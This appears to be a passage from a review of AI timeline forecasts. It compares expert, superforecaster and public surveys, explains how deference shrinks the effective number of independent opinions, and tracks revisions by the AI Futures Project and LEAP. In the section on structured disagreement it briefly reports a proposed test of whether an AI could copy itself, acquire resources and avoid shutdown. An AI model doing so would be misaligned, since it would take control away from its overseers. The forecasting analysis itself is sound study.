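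80,000 Hours finds a weakness in every group. Company leaders see new models first, but they have an incentive to exaggerate. AI researchers know the technology but gave inconsistent answers about tasks and occupations. Metaculus users and Samotsvety are probably unusually interested in AI. The superforecasters knew less about AI, and some of their forecasts about the growth of computing had already proved wrong. Nobody knows whether skill at forecasting elections and wars over a few months carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

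The review gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, although many experts expect it much later. This is a reasonable reading, but the table can't show how much the groups disagree. Three groups used Metaculus's definition and still gave dates ranging from 2027 to 2047, but the latest date comes from the oldest forecast, made before ChatGPT appeared. Samotsvety's own forecast date moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023, so some of the 18-year gap between that team and the superforecasters must reflect when each group was asked.

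LEAP's answers give a more recent figure on the same scale. A 25% unconditional chance corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.25 / 0.8, or about 31%, which the LEAP experts' forecast reaches around 2042. That is ten years later than the date for published AI researchers in the table, though both groups are experts and the AI researchers answered earlier.

Much of this gap may come from how the forecasts are combined. The ESPAI averages its respondents' curves, which gives more weight to a minority with very early dates than LEAP's medians do.

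### Doubts about current methods

AI researchers and company leaders seem to disagree about whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers led by the association's president, Francesca Rossi.

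AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies, and that about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 53% were from North America. If the regional pattern of the ESPAI applies here, a sample with more researchers from Asia might have been less skeptical.

The respondents considered current approaches in general, but the press often narrowed the question. The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, and TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models.

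They also gave no date, so the 76% is evidence of disagreement about methods and doesn't measure a gap in timelines. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea and expects that idea next year can choose "very unlikely", as can one who expects AGI in 300 years. Khoja and Hiscott gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 but thought long-term memory would need at least one breakthrough, so they might well have agreed with the majority.

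The respondents also differed from company leaders in their aims. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% of them prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and only 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. Several of the largest AI companies, by contrast, exist to build AGI.

### Company staff and AI safety researchers

People who work at the leading AI companies have rarely answered a timeline survey as a separate group. In LEAP's comparison, industry experts' forecasts resembled those of other experts, but only about a quarter of the industry experts worked at the five companies. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared participants from industry, academia and other groups, and found that most background factors were not significantly associated with the forecasts. Their "industry" group covers any company, and the share of people from industry among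 respondents was only 61% of the share among non-respondents.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

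The wider field was much more skeptical in the 2023 ESPAI, where the median participant gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. But the signatories had seen almost three more years of progress. AI might also automate most research long before it meets the survey's standard, which was doing every part of a researcher's job better and more cheaply than a person.

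The statement also contains no date or probability. An employee who thought there was a 20% chance of automating research within five years could have signed it, because even that chance might justify preparing. People who expect rapid progress were probably more likely to sign. The personal comments range from general concern to a warning by Leo Gao of OpenAI about a race towards an intelligence explosion, so the signatories evidently didn't all have the same forecast in mind.

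There is even less evidence on AI safety researchers. Grace and colleagues cite only two forecasts of transformative AI under the heading of AI safety experts, Cotra's median of 2040 and Karnofsky's of 2060, both from the same organization. The respondents to Epoch AI's survey, whose median HLMI date was 2030, shared the safety community's views, but not all of them worked on safety.

The two communities also overlap. Some people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* lead safety teams at Google, Meta and Anthropic. In a survey comparing "company staff" with "safety researchers", they could be counted in either group, and the choice might affect the result.

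### Gaps that survive a common definition

A fair test of disagreement needs the same question and roughly the same date. Several of the comparisons pass it.

| Groups | Year | Same question | Same period | Gap in median dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts and superforecasters, AGI | 2026 | Yes | Yes | 3 years |
| AI experts and robotics experts, HLMI | 2017 | Yes | Yes | 4 years |
| LEAP experts and public, eight-hour software tasks | 2026 | Yes | Yes | 7 years |
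| AGI conferences and most-cited AI authors, HLMI | 2012–13 | Yes | Yes | 10 years |
| AI experts and non-experts, HLMI | 2017 | Yes | Yes | 22 years |
| Researchers from Asia and North America, HLMI | 2016 | Yes | Yes | 44 years |
| AGI researchers and other AI researchers, public statements | Since 2000 | No | No | 18 years |
| Samotsvety and superforecasters, 25% chance of AGI | 2022–23 | Yes | No | 18 years |

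People answering the same question may have different events in mind. Some of the 44-year gap between forecasts from Asia and North America could come from different readings of "every task", especially as the gap almost disappeared for truck driving, which is much easier to picture. The small gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters is harder to attribute to different readings, because the institute's definition specifies the tasks, the human standard and the cost.

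Even the gaps that pass the test describe groups better than individuals. In an early wave, LEAP's panelists forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median was 25% for experts, 45% for superforecasters and 15% for the public. But a quarter of the experts answered 50% or more, and another quarter 10% or less. The other two groups' medians both fall within the middle half of the experts' answers, so knowing someone's group doesn't help much in predicting their answer.

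Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, finds that this uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Two imaginary experts show what such an equal split means. One has a forecast centered on 2040 and the other on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance of their pooled forecast is the average of their own variances plus the variance of their two central dates:

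10² + 10² = 200

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14 years. If the two experts agreed on 2050, it would fall only to 10 years.

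## Why people in the same community give similar dates

People at AGI conferences have given earlier dates than the most-cited AI authors, and researchers who trained in Asia have given earlier dates than those who trained in North America. Agreement within a group is stronger evidence when its members reached their dates independently. If fifty people studied the question separately and all arrived at 2040, their agreement would be strong evidence. It would be much weaker evidence if they had all read the same report, although their survey answers could look the same.

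### People who already hold the view

Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. Many of the people who choose to work in the field will therefore give early dates, even if they never influence one another. A commenter on Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, gives a parallel from philosophy. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialize in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. Religious students are more likely to choose that specialty, so the 70% doesn't show what an open-minded person would conclude after studying the arguments.

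If this selection effect is the whole explanation, newcomers will already hold the group's dates when they join and won't drift towards them afterwards. The evidence is indirect. In the ESPAI surveys, researchers' forecasts did not vary significantly with years in the field but did vary with the region of their first degree, which suggests that people bring their expectations with them. But few ESPAI participants had thought much about timelines, so the result may not hold for small groups that discuss them constantly.

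### Shared arguments and models

Members of a community also read the same reports, use the same models and hear about the same unpublished results. If this explains their agreement, their dates should move together when one of those inputs changes.

However, people can share a model and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's biological anchors model, leaving her estimate of the computation needed for training unchanged (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The chance that a developer could afford this computation by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved to around 2080, compared with 2050 in Cotra's 2020 report. Two people who use her model and reach the same date must therefore also agree on many of the numbers they put into it, or have differences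 that happen to cancel out.

### Deference and the effective number of opinions

Most people do not have time to make their own forecast, so they adopt the view of someone they trust. Clarke suspected that everything people in the AI safety community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. Members who heard the same date from many colleagues would then become too confident in it, because they would treat each repetition as independent evidence.

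Another commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach some new capability. When he asked why, they said that intelligent people they trusted thought so. He questioned a couple of those people, who said they had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis. The forecast came true about a year later, so deference had spread a correct belief, but the dozen reports together were little more evidence than a single report.

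In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety, named the three sources they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own judgment, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey didn't specify how much thought makes a view independent.

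A person may also defer without noticing. When a respected colleague says that AI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, the listener may believe the reasons persuaded them when it was mostly the colleague's reputation.

A short calculation shows how much deference matters. Suppose that *n* forecasters' errors all have the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

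σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For independent forecasters, *r* is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*. The correlated group is therefore as informative as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose size is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.

| Correlation | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
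| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of forecasters in a community have a correlation of *r*, the average of their forecasts can never be more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent forecasts, so surveying more of them soon adds little accuracy. For example, if each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 years, the error of the average of 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of 2 years when the errors are independent and about 11 years when their correlation is 0.3.

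This would be hard to detect from the answers alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the 100 forecasts would still have a standard deviation of about 17 years around their own average, so they would look almost as varied as independent forecasts.

The 0.3 is an illustration, and the true correlation for AI timelines is unknown. Clarke's guess about ten people implies a lower correlation. If ten independent forecasters were each copied by ten people, the average correlation between pairs of those 100 people would be 0.09, and the group would count as ten independent forecasters. The formula applies whatever causes the correlation, so a shared mistaken argument reduces the effective size of the group as much as copying that produces the same correlation.

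Some forecasters try to limit the problem. In the online discussion of Forethought's essay on broad timelines, one forecaster said they usually published probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, "to avoid deference cascades". Their median was somewhat later when they took other people's opinions into account. The best forecast for a person's own decisions may therefore differ from the one most useful to a survey.

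### Careers, funding and status

Researchers may feel pressure to name an early date if their grants depend on AI arriving soon, or a late one if their colleagues would respect them less for naming an early date. If these pressures affect forecasts, people should give different dates in public than in anonymous surveys, and should change their dates after changing jobs. Public statements tend to give earlier dates than surveys, but differences between the people who speak publicly and those surveyed could alone explain that. There is little support for the Maes–Garreau law, the related idea that people choose dates they hope to live to see.

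Status may also affect what people say about their sources. More respondents than Clarke expected said they relied on their own judgment, perhaps because it is "cool" to have an independent view. If so, members of the community are less independent than their answers suggest. Another commenter described the opposite of deference, in which members reject a skeptic such as Gary Marcus so firmly that his arguments make them expect AGI sooner.

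Funding for work on timelines has come from few sources. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Karnofsky. It later paid for a study of why people disagree about AI risk and recommended some of its participants. These ties show how closely connected the community is, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a date to please a funder.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that a central difficulty in forecasting threats to humanity is how long forecasters wait to learn whether they were accurate. Until then, they hear mostly from their colleagues, which may be why people in the same community give similar dates.

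### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If communities disagree mainly because they have heard different arguments, bringing them together should narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 169 superforecasters and experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

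*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all. The institute paid prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful. Because it couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it paid people on distant questions partly for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

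Hadshar gives the median answers to one question about the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 poll with Müller, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Participants also predicted when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, pass exams in general knowledge and programming, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

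For 2050, experts from all fields gave almost the same probability as the AI experts alone. With such small numbers this may be chance, but it suggests that the experts had more in common than technical knowledge of AI. They may have shared a connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

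Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially move either group. Their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 changed most clearly, with AI experts going from 6% to 3% and superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger thought news during the tournament might explain some of the change.

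The changes within the groups were larger. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by 42% on the question about Bostrom and by 38% on the date of the system that could pass the tests. This is unusually direct evidence of a community settling on similar dates as its members talk, though it doesn't show whether they were persuaded or deferred to others. The AI experts moved apart on both questions, but only five people answered one and nine the other, so one person changing their mind could have caused that.

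The format may have made persuasion harder. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants waited more than a week for replies and hardly got to know their teammates, most of whom went by anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited risk estimates from a book by Toby Ord, whom the expert's community trusted, and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinions.

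Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. If skeptical superforecasters and worried experts were both underrepresented, the full communities were even further apart than the participants.

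A survey after the tournament showed that the forecasts were unsettled. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the economy as profoundly. This was lower than the 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within fifty years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. The experts were inconsistent in the same way. The superforecasters still gave lower probabilities than the experts on all of these questions, so the difference between the two groups is more stable than any particular date.

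### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute made a second attempt with fewer people and more supervision. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They therefore built the large gap between the groups into the study's design.

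The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarize the other's view. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

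Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, although a few people still felt misunderstood.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Skeptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

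Part of the reason is mathematical. To be consistent, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% must see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So someone with a very low forecast must expect most evidence to leave it very low.

The groups largely agreed that AI would probably become highly capable by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Displacement is closer to the Singularity as Vinge and Good imagined it. Two people could therefore give similar answers about human-level AI but differ by about four centuries on the Singularity as most people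 understand it.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to views that have little to do with AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and was more willing to follow a long argument to an unusual conclusion. Similarly, participants in the earlier tournament who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while experts gave 19%.

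Well-informed people can disagree indefinitely if they start from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people must all believe the same thing if they start with the same probabilities, trust one another's reasoning, and all know what the others now believe. These participants knew one another's forecasts and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions did not hold. Different starting probabilities are the obvious possible explanation, although Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the earlier tournament may also have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views.

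The collaboration also produced evidence of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something, but they could not rule out plain conformity.

### When agreement comes from better evidence

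Shared knowledge can produce agreement without groupthink, as when doctors examining the same X-ray agree more than untrained people would. A community may likewise agree on an early date because its members have seen unreleased models or know the technical literature well. Deferring to someone better informed can also make individual forecasts more accurate, although it leaves the group with fewer independent opinions.

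Near-term forecasts can help test whether one group has better evidence than another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the XPT forecasts on four measures of AI progress. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. This supports the claim that the experts knew something about AI that the superforecasters did not. But progress on all four measures was faster than forecasters expected, so a group that expected fast progress for bad reasons would also have scored well. Across all the resolved questions, the most accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates of long-term risk.

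Avital Morris and the institute's staff point out that people who disagreed strongly about existential risk often expected the same things to happen in the next few years. Both groups would therefore score equally well on many of the short-term questions, whichever is right about the distant future.

Experiments could separate the causes more directly. Researchers could show unreleased results to randomly chosen outsiders. If the outsiders then adopted the insiders' dates, private evidence would be a good explanation for the cluster. Researchers could also question people before they join a community, a few years after they join, and after they leave. Early dates before joining would suggest selection, and a quick return to later dates after leaving would suggest social pressure or incentives. To measure deference, researchers could see how many followers change their dates when a respected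 forecaster announces a new one without giving reasons.

The XPT question about Bostrom will provide another test in 2030, but it will be informative mainly if he affirms that AGI exists. AI experts gave a 9% chance that he would do so by then, and superforecasters gave 1%. A reader who starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely to have the right probability should become 90% confident in the experts if he does. If he doesn't, her confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 52%.

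## How forecasts have been revised and how accurate they have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts the Singularity in 2045. But forecasters often revise their dates and explain why, and many also predict what AI will do within a year or two. Enough of those short-range forecasts have now reached their target dates to compare them with events.

### The AI Futures Project since 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and they kept the old dates partly because changing them would have been annoying.

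The AI Futures Project has since published several updates, which use these milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI |
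| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the project's members give a date for AGI, they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher is closest to the machine in Good's argument, because it can design its successors without human help. The first two definitions depend on choices that no company is likely to face exactly as described, so somebody will have to judge whether a system qualifies.

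Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland at first disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed their median dates from old statements, and it infers from one statement that Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018. By November 2020 it was about 2030. Lifland's was still 2060 in 2021, when he discounted early dates because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to go into AI safety. He moved to 2050 in 2022, after AI scored much higher than he had predicted on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

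| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

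Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. This suggests he was underreacting to new evidence, because a forecaster who expects to keep revising a date in one direction should make the whole change at once. Since then, both men have moved their forecasts both earlier and later.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did. Most of the change came from modeling differently how AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and less came from new evidence from 2025. The later dates of January 2026 therefore did not mean that AI had slowed down much.

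In April 2026 the dates moved about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by 4 × log₂3, or about six months, which is roughly a third of his revision.

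*AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes a smaller change by FutureSearch, which had contributed to the original forecasts. FutureSearch had expected superhuman coders in 2032, later than the scenario's authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. In April 2026 it moved its date to 2031.

By August the project had a second way to date the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, so the waiting time is

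*d* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

where *U*₀ is the uplift now, *U*₁ is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and five months. They give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

The weakest of Kokotajlo's three numbers is today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and 4 gives September 2027. The forecasters acknowledged such uncertainty, and Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

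### The update of November 2026

METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

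The team moved its dates much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, the earliest date in the group. In November, the members' medians ranged from May to November 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. All of these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the team urges the industry to pause in the same update.

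The team reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also kept only the simulations from its existing model in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In half of those, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027.

This filtering does little to fix a model that had just failed. If a model gives an event a chance of less than 4% and the event happens, the model probably has a fault, and the few simulations that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The result also depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3.

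In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were months late in accepting the evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He also thought some people were now overreacting.

### LEAP's repeated question about 2040

Most experts have revised their views far less. In summer 2025 the LEAP panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 compares with the rise of humans.

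The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which these averages don't show. About 15% of the participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Among experts, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

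Level 10 is the closest level on the scale to a Singularity. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach it by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. The panel's revision was smaller partly because its answers were due before the summer's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

### The milestones of 2016

For a while, AI researchers' forecasts seemed very accurate. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the forecasts that the 2016 ESPAI had collected for 32 narrower milestones. As far as he could judge the dates, the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still could not beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. They had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

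The 2022 survey used the same milestones and wording, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and the researchers had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Some had been reached before the survey. A program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, for example, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that they had placed between four and ten years away. The order in which they expected machines to master the tasks was also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

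Alexander suggests that researchers give whatever number of years sounds right for a task's difficulty: about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. If AI happens to master the medium tasks in 2022, a forecast of "six years" will look prescient if it was made in 2016 and foolish if it was made in 2022. The data partly fit his suggestion. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had kept giving the same number of years.

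By that account, the good result for 2016 was partly due to luck. It also covered only the milestones that Alexander could already judge, and most of the hard ones were still decades from their forecast dates.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey is a cleaner test of accuracy because its questions had exact answers and a one-year deadline. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI's test scores, revenue and public profile at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

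| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
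| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. Some had help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the starting scores to 71.7% in software and 24% in mathematics. Their worst error was underestimating revenue, which grew almost fivefold. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the growth rates many of them assumed would have led to a forecast of only about $19 billion.

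They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so someone who had answered 50% each time would have scored about as well.

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical experts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Cotra, whose biological anchors model in 2020 gave a median of 2050, finished third. Kokotajlo, who is on the project's staff, had his weakest results relative to other forecasters on the machine learning problems, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

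### How the AI 2027 scenario has held up

The scenario contains many numerical predictions, so its pace can be compared with that of actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) divided the actual pace by the predicted pace for each measure and found that events overall were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, raised the estimate to 75% in July, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

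In the scenario, superhuman coders enter wide use at a leading company in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028. At 90%, it would happen around the end of May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, which would cause further delay unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

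The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted, while its annualized revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks was at 104% of the pace that the project's model implied, but at only 66% of the pace of its published curve, which contained an error.

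The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, and the overall figure depends on how they combine the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The non-numerical parts of the story are even harder to grade, and FutureSearch admits that nobody can measure how many of a story's details came true. It still finds the parallels with real events unnerving, including a model that acquires hacking skills as a by-product of learning to code.

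### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's comparison

The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 underestimated the pace of progress, and this sometimes became clear within weeks. In the April 2026 wave, experts expected the time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

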